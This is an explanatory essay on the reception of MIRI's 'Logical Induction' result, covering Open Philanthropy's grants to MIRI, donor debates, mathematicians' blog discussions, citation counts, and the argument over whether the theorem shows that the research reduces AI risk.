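Soares also used logical induction to help readers guess whether they would like MIRI's new projects, whose details it would not publish. He told them that if they weren't excited about logical inductors or MIRI's work on decision theory, they probably wouldn't be excited about the new projects either. He acknowledged that the secrecy would make it harder for prospective donors to know whether the work was worth supporting.

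## What did funders do after reading it?

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and one of its two stated reasons was a favourable review of logical induction. No other funding decision is so clearly linked to the result. The foundation had given MIRI $500,000 for one year in 2016, despite its low opinion of MIRI's mathematics, so the new grant raised its annual support to $1.25 million. The increase came earlier than Daniel Dewey had predicted in December 2016, when he told donors that the foundation would probably give the same amount in 2017 and was likely to change it only in 2018.

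### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy received a "very positive" review from a machine learning researcher it did not name. It described the researcher as interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the field generally. The foundation had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

Its other reason was that it had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. In 2016 it had chosen $500,000 partly because of what that amount would signal. The new grant of $1.25 million a year was within the range it had already considered justifiable then, so part of the increase may not have required new evidence about the research.

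The foundation now saw a "much more robust" case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other AI safety work. It was still sceptical of the research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. It also said that one such review would not generally lead it to offer a lab a comparable grant. This review counted for more because the foundation already liked other things about MIRI, including its distinctive perspective and its long history of work on the problem.

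A funder can pay more for research that it still expects to fail if its estimate of the chance of success has risen. To take invented numbers, suppose the research is worth $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. At a 1% chance of success it is worth $1 million, and at 4% it is worth $4 million, so the funder should be willing to pay four times as much.

MIRI told its supporters that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half from other donors.

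Those donors could not read the review. In early 2018 a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked the foundation what criteria it had used. The foundation replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The reader complained that a grant more than seven times as large as the last had come with a far shorter explanation, and that a panel of experts would have been more reliable than one expert. In the second complaint, the reader overlooked the advisers, whose doubts the foundation was still taking into account. But outsiders could not tell whether the reviewer admired the proofs, expected the result to help make AI safe, or both.

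### How far should one good review move a funder?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose lukewarm reviews of earlier papers have left a funder 20% confident that a group's research is strong. The funder then shows a new result to one outstanding researcher, who has a 40% chance of being enthusiastic if the group's research is strong and a 5% chance if it is weak. An enthusiastic response is eight times as likely if the research is strong, so it raises the odds that the research is strong from 1:4 to 2:1, and the funder's confidence from 20% to 67%.

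Now suppose the funder showed the result to five such researchers and four were unmoved. A researcher is unmoved with probability 60% if the research is strong and 95% if it is weak, so each unmoved researcher multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. Four of them multiply the odds by about 0.16, and the one enthusiast multiplies them by 8. Together, the five opinions multiply the odds by 8 × 0.16, or about 1.3, which raises the funder's probability that the research is strong from 20% to only 24%. This update is the same whether the funder had planned to ask five people or stopped at the first enthusiast.

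A donor who hears only about the enthusiast and assumes the funder asked nobody else will estimate 67%. If the donor knows the funder asked five people but hears only that at least one was enthusiastic, the estimate should be about 50%.

Open Philanthropy said it had previously found no one comparably excited, which implies that it had consulted other people, but it did not say how many or whether any of them had studied logical induction. A researcher who was unmoved by the April papers, or who never read the long September one, does not count as one of the four in the example. If the earlier opinions were all about earlier work, the funder has already included them in its 20%, and the new review deserves nearly its full weight. The foundation described "a significant update" that left it sceptical on balance, which is compatible with either case.

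### The $1,000 bet

A year before the grant, Gregory Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not evaluate its research more favourably. The loser would donate to a charity of the winner's choice. Of the commenters on MIRI's October 2016 appeal, Lewis had worried most about the quality of MIRI's results.

Lewis had explained his doubts in a long exchange with Soares, who blamed the poor 2016 review partly on misunderstandings. Lewis said that this explanation made MIRI seem more like "a mystical tradition than a research group", and he thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problem or doing mediocre research. He thought academic papers and the respect of other researchers would change his mind, but further explanations from MIRI would not. He wrote that if logical induction took off, the problem would probably fix itself.

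Soares thought this was a reasonable position. He said that donors who disliked risk were right to wait for clearer demonstrations of success.

They also discussed why MIRI's fundraiser was going badly. With four days left, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was perhaps 35–60% of what past fundraisers would suggest. Soares wondered whether donors now expected Open Philanthropy to pay. Lewis suggested that the foundation's published criticism had made them less willing to give. If Lewis was right, lost donations had offset part of the 2016 grant, but neither of them had evidence from donors.

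Shulman won the bet, and the $1,000 went to MIRI. Lewis wrote that he was "wiser, albeit poorer" and that MIRI was evidently doing better on a crucial problem than he had thought.

The bet was about a funder's opinion, which Shulman was well placed to predict. In December 2016, Nick Beckstead, who had led that year's investigation, wrote that Shulman and Paul Christiano had both argued to him that MIRI's grant should have been larger, and added that neither was wholly impartial. Shulman also took part in a programme in which outside investigators recommended grants to Open Philanthropy. Still, Lewis had said in advance what kind of evidence would sway him, and an eminent researcher's praise for logical induction was close to it.

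### What individual donors said

In December 2016 MIRI pointed its supporters to four recent evaluations by Dewey, Beckstead, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ben Hoskin that favoured giving to MIRI. All four appeared after the logical induction paper, but Dewey, Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt didn't mention the paper in their case for MIRI.

Dewey and Beckstead contributed to a list of staff suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy published that month. Dewey took most of his reasons for suggesting MIRI from the foundation's explanation of its 2016 grant. The first was that MIRI was one of the few organisations ready to use more money on the problem it was working on. He also valued its habit of concentrating on whatever it thought most effective, even though he disagreed with its judgement. He advised donors not to treat the foundation's grant as decisive evidence.

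Beckstead mostly agreed with Dewey, and added that MIRI had at least a couple of promising researchers it could not afford to hire on a trial basis. His impressions of AI risk had also been moving closer to Yudkowsky's, and he thought they might well move further. Some people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he warned that they would probably say less in public than its supporters.

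Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave to MIRI for the first time that year. He wrote that his opinion of its approach had changed only a little, while the field around it had changed more. Safety research using mainstream machine learning was growing quickly and was short of people, whereas MIRI was short of money and did a kind of work that others might neglect. He guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for donors compared with people deciding where to work. He singled out one piece of MIRI's research for praise, a theoretical foundation for classical game theory.

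Cotton-Barratt also thought Open Philanthropy had been "bemusingly unfair" to compare the work it reviewed to that of an unsupervised graduate student. In a new field, he argued, finding a precise way to state a problem can be the main achievement, and the proofs may then be easy. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the foundation's advisers, replied that the reviewers had cared about this too. Cotton-Barratt accepted the point and concluded that he and the foundation really differed over how to treat research whose value its authors could not explain clearly. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt because its staff had once failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, but had succeeded more than a year later. The foundation, by contrast, suspected that there might be less to explain.

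Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, defended the same attitude with an argument from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that young sciences go through a period in which no work wins general agreement, because researchers do not yet agree on the basics. Salamon thought AI safety was in that period, so a funder should not expect good research to look good to everyone. The same argument could equally be used to defend bad research. One reader of the discussion, who was considering a donation, wanted a firmer basis for deciding. The reader thought logical induction was the main example of MIRI's theory-building, had heard little about it from researchers outside MIRI, and asked Steinhardt whether he had read it.

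Hoskin's comparison of charities, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, relied on published articles. He asked, among other things, whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway. This test favors MIRI, which chose its problems partly because other people were neglecting them, but a paper that nobody else would have written isn't necessarily useful.

### Larger grants, shorter explanations

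Open Philanthropy made two more general grants to MIRI, and both came with less explanation than the grant of 2017.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Several benefits, despite strong reservations about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | The review of logical induction, and less worry about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
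| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

The 2019 figure includes money that Open Philanthropy added that November. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee had set the amount. It explained the 2020 grant in almost the same words. Neither write-up mentions logical induction or assesses any newer research.

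The committee consisted of the foundation's staff and trusted outside advisers. Its members read material from the organisations, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget. The foundation then averaged their proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the foundation adopted this method because it struggled to decide how large such grants should be and to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it. The foundation also warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate how deep its investigations were. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

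The four grants total $14.6 million. The foundation attributed only the 2017 increase to new evidence about MIRI's research, though a donor could easily have read the grants' growth as growing confidence in that research. By 2020 the foundation's support came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of the budgets MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 the foundation had aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

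### The research that the money paid for

The 2017 grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on whatever it thought best, and money given partly because of a good review of logical induction helped to pay for quite different research. MIRI was already starting to explore new research directions, as it announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), and these became its largest focus for the next three years. The work was mostly secret and aimed to find practical foundations for AI systems that people could align, without the usual method of training neural networks by small repeated adjustments.

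In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

People have sometimes taken this as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. When a forum reader did so, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it was scaling back only the projects begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. The 2020 update was fairly positive about that work. One of Abram Demski's highlights of the year, for example, was an essay on logical induction. He said one could see it as "merely an explanation of the older logical induction result", but he thought it pointed to an important shift in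 perspective.

### From research to public warnings

MIRI's leaders came to doubt that anybody would solve the alignment problem in time. In 2023, the public and politicians also took warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarised the new strategy, which made public communication and policy the top priority in the hope of an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a note to the strategy announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage beyond the short term.

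The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered keeping the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding but decided against it. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work" and for making a real attempt at a crucial problem.

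This judgement was more about time than the quality of the mathematics, and some supporters found it odd. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader pointed out that a halt to AI development is useful because of what people do with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on the problems it thought people would then have to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations.

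The researchers then had to find their own money. Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several researchers. According to a commenter involved in the effort, AFFINE received only relatively small amounts, and researchers would probably still have to apply separately.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon. He said his main research question was when one intelligence can trust another, including a later version of itself, and that he would also continue the broader project of deconfusion. He did not offer logical induction as a reason to fund him, although its theorem about self-trust concerns the same question. It came up only in the comments, where it was suggested as a joke name for a subscriber tier. Demski also said that secret research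 at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and that he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. MIRI (2024) attributed this to major support in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced ambitions for alignment research. It spent about $1.75 million in 2016, the year it published "Logical Induction", and between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

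MIRI (2025) appealed for $6 million in December 2025. It described a communications team of about seven people, a team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's only mention of current technical work was that it continued to support "a small amount" of alignment research. Its projected 2026 budget included $2.3 million for "research", but MIRI used that heading largely for governance. The appeal did not mention logical induction.

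The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The combined $3.4 million was 57% of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. Early in 2026, MIRI also received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the donations roughly tripled its reserves. The total of about $16.3 million is more than Open Philanthropy's four general grants combined, and MIRI had asked for it mainly to warn people about AI.

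During the fundraiser, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which of MIRI's past projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, named the book and the agent foundations team. He said that the team had produced "a ton of good research" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, but he did not name a theorem. He thought the research push that ended around 2020 had been the right bet, though it had led to essentially nothing. He added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less money to MIRI.

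## How did mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers receive it?

The specialists who discussed logical induction publicly in 2016 were mostly curious about it, and a few were excited. Hardly any of them said how much of the paper, which is well over a hundred pages long, they had read. A shortened version passed peer review at a conference in 2017, but the full paper seems never to have appeared in a journal, and other researchers have cited it fairly rarely.

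In October 2016 MIRI pointed donors to "recent discussion on math blogs", meaning Shtetl-Optimized, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. MIRI also put both blogs at the top of the research news in its newsletter that month (MIRI 2016). Gregory Lewis, the commenter who later lost the $1,000 bet, objected that the people blogging about the paper were former staff or already within MIRI's "sphere of influence".

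### Readers of Aaronson's blog

Some of Aaronson's readers wanted a theory of this kind before they knew that MIRI had one. On 3 September, nine days before MIRI's announcement, a reader commenting on Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized Open Thread* (2016) asked what it means to say that an unproved conjecture is "probably" true, and whether anyone could make precise the idea that some conjectures are more likely to be true than others. Researchers who study the difficulty of computational problems depend on such judgements, and often value a theorem mainly as evidence for some other conjecture. Someone replied that Aaronson had once tried to argue for a famous conjecture, P ≠ NP, in this way. This person disliked reducing everything we know about a statement to a single number.

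On 13 September a reader called Sniffnoy mentioned MIRI's new paper and, after reading the summary, thought MIRI might have found "the first sensible notion" of logical probability. Eight hours later Sniffnoy had read the introduction and did not expect to get much further. Sniffnoy thought it looked like a defect that logical inductors fail Gaifman's condition on general claims, but wondered whether it could count as one if no method with their other properties could avoid it.

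Another reader recommended Will Sawin and Abram Demski's 2013 proof that the condition conflicts with other reasonable demands. Sniffnoy could not follow the end of the proof, and he and the other reader traced the confusion to notation. Logicians use the symbol Π₂ both for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that..." and for the sets of numbers that formulas of this form define, and Sawin and Demski meant the sentences. This was the most technical exchange about the paper in the thread, though it concerned an earlier proof.

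Aaronson did not comment on logical induction in the September thread. He was reading it, since he answered a question about a pardon for Edward Snowden while the discussion was going on. He did not write a post about the result that month either. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told a donor in October that Aaronson had a favourable opinion of it. That opinion deserves some weight, because Aaronson had written about the problem in 2013, but the September thread contains only his readers' views of the result.

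Two other blogs mentioned the paper that week, and neither tried to assess the proofs. Slate Star Codex's *Links 9/16* (2016) called it "apparently a big step", though the blog's author admitted to not really being qualified to have an opinion. The Bayesian Investor Blog called the result "potentially important" and recommended a video to readers who found the paper too hard. It also suggested that the result lets us evade Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is an overstatement because the theorem still applies to arithmetic.

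### The n-Category Café

Qiaochu Yuan introduced the paper to the Café's readers on 19 September, in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. He was excited by the ideas and hoped mathematicians would pay them more attention. Speaking "very speculatively", he also hoped they might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use to decide which conjectures to believe.

His example was an argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway about Fermat primes. The nth Fermat number is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, plus 1. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, and nobody has found another. A large number N about which nothing else is known has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1.44/2ⁿ for the nth Fermat number. Mathematicians have shown that the numbers from n = 5 to n = 32 are not prime. The chances from n = 33 onwards add up to about 3 in 10 billion,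 so another Fermat prime is very unlikely. Boklan and Conway refined this rough calculation.

Logical induction explains only part of this reasoning. If there are no more Fermat primes, a logical inductor will eventually give each new Fermat number almost no chance of being prime, long before anyone can test it. But "there are no more Fermat primes" is a single sentence, and if arithmetic cannot prove it, the theory does not guarantee that its probability will settle close to 1.

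One reader asked how the algorithm worked, and Oscar Cunningham gave a good short explanation. He simplified one step by saying that the combined trader places no bets at the prices the algorithm finds. In fact, it may still place bets that gain almost nothing. Another reader suggested testing the method against programs that compute a distant digit of pi without computing the earlier ones. Nobody took up the suggestion, and the algorithm is far too slow for a serious test.

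### Can a logical inductor recognise an analogy?

The most searching response came from David Corfield, a philosopher whose book *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* has a chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics. He was not hostile to the project. When he worked on the subject around 2003, many people doubted that probability had any place in mathematics, and he thought they were ignoring how mathematicians talk.

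Corfield gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's conjecture, but it persuaded the experts that both conjectures were true. Morgan called this paradoxical. Corfield thought it was perfectly reasonable if mathematicians have degrees of belief, since Poincaré's conjecture follows from Thurston's and confidence in Thurston's can therefore carry over to it.

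Corfield also suggested why explaining an old fact can support a new theory, even though ordinary probability theory gives no credit for a fact that was already certain. He imagined someone working out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, in terms of its height h and the radii R and r of its two ends. The correct answer is π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²). This person gives their formula a 50% chance of being right. A friend then points out that setting h = 0 gives the correct area for a flat ring.

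The person already knew the area of a ring and has now learned that the formula gives it. A correct formula must pass this test. Suppose they had put the chance that the formula is correct at 50%, and the chance that it is wrong but still passes at 10%. The total chance of passing was then 60%, so their confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Several readers agreed that the puzzle comes from assuming logical omniscience, because a reasoner who already knew every consequence of the formula could learn nothing from the friend.

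Corfield was disappointed that the algorithm cannot focus on a chosen question, and he asked whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture wasn't "one of the most interesting aspects of this field". The mathematician Mike Shulman didn't see the connection at first. He thought if no algorithm could overcome the limitation, that would be an interesting discovery, because it would mean nobody can tell in advance which mathematical statements bear on each other.

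Corfield explained that he had analogy in mind. George Pólya, whose work on plausible reasoning he was following, held that if A resembles B and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. Leonhard Euler used such a resemblance to find the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. The function (sin x)/x is zero at π, 2π, 3π and so on, and at the corresponding negative numbers. Euler treated it as if it were a polynomial, which can be written as a product with one factor for each zero:

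(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)...

Multiplying this out gives an x² term with coefficient −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π². The known series for (sin x)/x begins 1 − x²/6, so the sum must be π²/6. The answer is right, although Karl Weierstrass's theorem, which justifies the step, belongs to a theory Euler did not have. Corfield wanted to know what made Euler expect the resemblance to hold. He thought any reasonably complete account of mathematical belief should cover this skill.

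Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that in one sense a logical inductor detects every analogy that a fast program can detect. Suppose a program can quickly list two sequences of hard statements, φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another, and that φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false. The inductor's day-n prices for φₙ and ψₙ will then grow close as n increases, except where a difference between the prices makes its predictions more accurate.

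The traders bring this about. If the market keeps pricing φₙ at 80 cents and ψₙ at 40, a trader can collect 40 cents by selling a share of φₙ and buying one of ψₙ. If both statements are true or both are false, the shares cancel and the trader keeps the 40 cents. If only φₙ is true, the trader loses 60 cents overall. When the statements agree 95% of the time, the trader gains at least 35 cents per pair on average, so the market can't keep pricing them this way.

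Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies could be written as two lists of statements that match one for one. Benson-Tilsen agreed, then offered a more general argument. If human mathematicians make their creative leaps by some procedure, a fast program can presumably carry it out and use it to trade. A logical inductor must eventually predict at least as well as that program, and so at least as well as the mathematicians.

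This second argument would work for any skill at predicting mathematics, so we learn nothing from it about analogy in particular. It also guarantees good predictions only in the long run, over many similar statements, whereas Euler had to decide whether to trust a single resemblance. Yuan replied to Corfield that how people use analogies is probably a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think. That describes the paper's aim fairly, but Garrabrant and colleagues had listed the ability to concentrate on relevant questions as something a good reasoner should have, so Corfield was judging the paper by one of their own standards.

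Two well-known mathematicians also commented, both on neighbouring ideas. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with "pseudo-distributions", roughly, assignments of numbers that simple enough tests cannot distinguish from real probabilities. Tao noted that the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. He gave no opinion of logical induction, so his comment is evidence only that the subject interested him.

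John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which studies how to decide well when thinking takes time and effort. He expected it to matter for a theory of mathematical probability, and then for AI that can do mathematics. In the last comment in the thread, Nate Soares, another of the paper's authors, said he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He listed some open questions, such as how a reasoner should choose which computations to run, and asked Baez which directions would excite him.

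### How close were they to MIRI?

Lewis was largely right about the people who praised the paper, but less so about those who questioned it. He believed Yuan had once worked for MIRI, and asked Soares to confirm it. Baez also had contact with MIRI, since *Results from MIRI's December workshop* recommends his blog post about an earlier MIRI workshop on logic and probability. But Corfield came to the subject through Pólya and his own book, and Shulman said he hadn't read anything about how the algorithm worked. In the discussion of analogy, the main defence of the paper came from one of its authors.

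Aaronson is harder to classify. Soares told Lewis that he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms, and Lewis apologised in case he had overstated the connection. Aaronson's *Archive for September, 2016* includes a talk in which he said that he had many friends in the "Singularity / Friendly AI movement" and saw them whenever he passed through the San Francisco area. In the same talk he mentioned designing a scheme for unforgeable quantum money with Paul Christiano, and in another post he called Holden Karnofsky a friend. Both men had just taken part in the review that found MIRI's mathematics unimpressive, so Aaronson's friendships gave him no obvious reason to favour MIRI over its critics.

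An academic from outside AI and decision theory joined Lewis's exchange with Soares and reported that respect for MIRI was steadily rising in universities, even among people the academic would not have expected to know of it. This report was second-hand and was not specifically about logical induction.

Friendship with an author is a good reason to discount someone's enthusiasm, but it matters less for a specific mathematical argument, which other people can check. The blog discussions contained plenty of enthusiasm and some good questions about what the theorem means, but nobody in them reported working through one of the paper's longer proofs and finding it correct. The strongest known endorsement from an outside expert is still the unpublished one that Open Philanthropy obtained in 2017.

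One of MIRI's researchers guessed that about half of mathematicians with the right interests might like the result. The Café's thread is consistent with that guess but can't confirm it, because readers who found the paper boring had no reason to comment.

### From preprint to conference

Garrabrant and colleagues released "Logical Induction" as a preprint in September 2016 and were still revising it in December 2020. On 21 September 2016 they also posted it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive where theoretical computer scientists share new results. This brought it to the attention of people with the right training, but posting there doesn't involve full peer review.

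The shortened version, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", appeared in 2017 at the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, which brings together logicians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers who study reasoning. Its acceptance means that referees from the academic fields closest to MIRI's work thought the result worth presenting, but not that they checked all the proofs, which are much too long for a conference paper.

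In October 2016 Bensinger mentioned journal submissions to a reader, but no journal version of the full paper seems to have appeared. An outsider cannot tell whether journals rejected the paper, asked for changes that its authors never made, or never received it. MIRI could get work through academic review when it tried. In 2016 its researchers and associates co-authored two papers at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which MIRI considered a top venue.

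MIRI also had less reason than a university group to persist. Bensinger told the same reader that one advantage of working at a nonprofit was freedom from the pressure to publish, and that it would make no sense for MIRI to recreate that pressure. Soares already thought his staff had spent too long writing up the paper. A year of correspondence with referees would have left MIRI less time for new research, but it would have given donors the kind of outside check that Lewis was asking for.

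The missing journal review matters more for the proofs of a logical inductor's many properties than for the proof that one exists. The existence proof is short, and a mathematician can check its main steps in an afternoon. The proofs of the properties are much longer and involve careful constructions of traders, so mistakes could survive there more easily. Over years of revision, the authors presumably fixed some of the bugs that Soares had expected, but they were checking their own work.

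### Citations and later critics

The Longterm Wiki, a website that collects material about AI risk, lists 39 citations for the paper and classes one of them as "influential". The total works out to about four a year since 2016. A standard tool in logic or machine learning would probably have hundreds.

The count is rough. An index can easily miss citations when a paper exists in several versions, and it usually leaves out work that never became a formal paper, which included much of the early follow-up. In October 2016 MIRI listed four new posts about variations on logical inductors and their properties on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for research on MIRI's problems. One was called "The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex", which means that averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always give another logical inductor. Counting such posts would make the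 result look more fruitful, but mostly among people who already shared MIRI's interests.

A low citation count is also weak evidence about whether the theorem is correct or deep. Few researchers work on logical uncertainty, and the algorithm is too slow for the much larger number who want something they can run. Most of the scientists who haven't cited the paper have probably never had reason to consider it, rather than having read and rejected it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers did respond to the April papers with something like rejection, but no comparable public criticism of the proofs in "Logical Induction" is known. That is mild evidence that the proofs are correct, though it would be stronger if many people had looked for mistakes.

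Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, whose 2024 objections to the treatment of "there is a number such that..." came up earlier, wanted to replace the theory. They proposed betting on such statements through a game. In a bet on "for every x there is a y with some property", one player picks x to make the statement fail, the other answers with y, and checking the two numbers directly settles the bet. They connected this approach to constructivism, the philosophical view that a mathematical object exists only if we can construct it.

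Their paper shows that logical induction had become something a new theory of betting on mathematics needed to position itself against.

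## Does a real theorem show that the research reduces AI risk?

Logical induction is good evidence that MIRI's researchers could produce original mathematics, but much weaker evidence that their mathematics makes AI safer. To conclude from the theorem that the research reduces risk, a donor has to accept five claims. MIRI never listed them in this form, but Soares and Bensinger relied on most of them when they answered donors' questions in 2016.

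1. The researchers started from a real confusion about how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.
2. They reached a theorem that outsiders respect.
3. Their way of working therefore produces real mathematics, and will probably do so again.
4. Mathematics of this kind makes it clearer how advanced AI systems reason.
5. That clarity lowers the risk from those systems.

The evidence for the first two claims is fairly strong. Good, Savage and Hacking had written about the confusion long before MIRI did. The result impressed an eminent machine learning researcher and passed peer review at a conference, although hardly anyone outside MIRI has reported checking the longer proofs. The theorem gives some support to the claim about MIRI's way of working, but very little to the two claims about AI, which have drawn most of the disagreement.

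### What one success shows about a method

One success is weaker evidence that a group is productive if the group has tried many problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a productive group has a 20% chance of getting an admired theorem out of each problem it works on, and a mediocre group has a 5% chance. If a group tries one problem, success is four times as likely if the group is productive. But if it tries ten problems and succeeds exactly once, the evidence slightly favours the group being mediocre, because a productive group has a 27% chance of that result and a mediocre group has a 32% chance.

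Outsiders cannot count MIRI's attempts, but MIRI considered several of them successful. Soares told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and gave logical induction as one example. Another came from game theory. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Andrew Critch used ideas from Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to show that two different programs can cooperate without leaving themselves open to betrayal.

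Soares admitted that MIRI chose its problems using mathematical intuitions that it struggled to explain. He hoped outsiders would find these intuitions easier to judge once MIRI had a longer record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

MIRI's next big project after logical induction was a much larger, secret research push that began in 2017 and had largely failed by the end of 2020. In November 2018, MIRI described it as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". The people who misjudged this project were the same ones who had been right to be excited about logical induction.

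This may be because one project was more clearly defined than the other. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, the employee who called the agent foundations team a success, said that MIRI's smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than its larger or vaguer ones. Logical induction was a clear project at least by April 2016, when MIRI had named two properties and wanted one algorithm with both. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the group could solve other well-defined problems than that it could solve alignment.

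Sabien thought MIRI's staff were fairly good at estimating their own chances of success, but he gave no figures. He also told donors he could not offer analogies from past projects, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

### Dewey's basic-science case

Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published his own assessment of HRAD on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017. He and his colleagues had tried to write down detailed arguments for the research, but none captured MIRI's views well or persuaded him, so he used a simpler one.

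The argument begins with the worry that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough. If the designers have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one is likely to end in catastrophe. So they need to understand what they are doing, starting with a good theory of reasoning. The argument relies on the general value of understanding, especially against dangers nobody has yet thought of, and includes no example of a particular accident that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent.

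Dewey compared this research to basic science. Michael Faraday, James Clerk Maxwell, Albert Einstein, John Nash and Alan Turing made discoveries that would have been hard to predict. Basic science can also help engineers directly, for instance by giving them a language for stating guarantees about a system or helping them design better tests.

He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the existing theories of induction and decision-making are unsatisfying, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that we should be very worried if we couldn't describe an advanced system in a way that made us confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would supply such a description.

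Dewey's main reason was that he could not find a single case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction came closest to being finished HRAD theories, and they did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. If HRAD were going to apply to advanced AI, he would have expected some early results to apply to the AI of the day. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, and he thought logical uncertainty might do the same. But he considered inspiration a much weaker reason for the research than the one MIRI gave.

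Dewey also worried that engineers could use an HRAD theory only by approximating it, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. A neural network that predicts its next input may in principle approximate Solomonoff's method, but he doubted that describing it this way would help anyone understand how it works or might fail.

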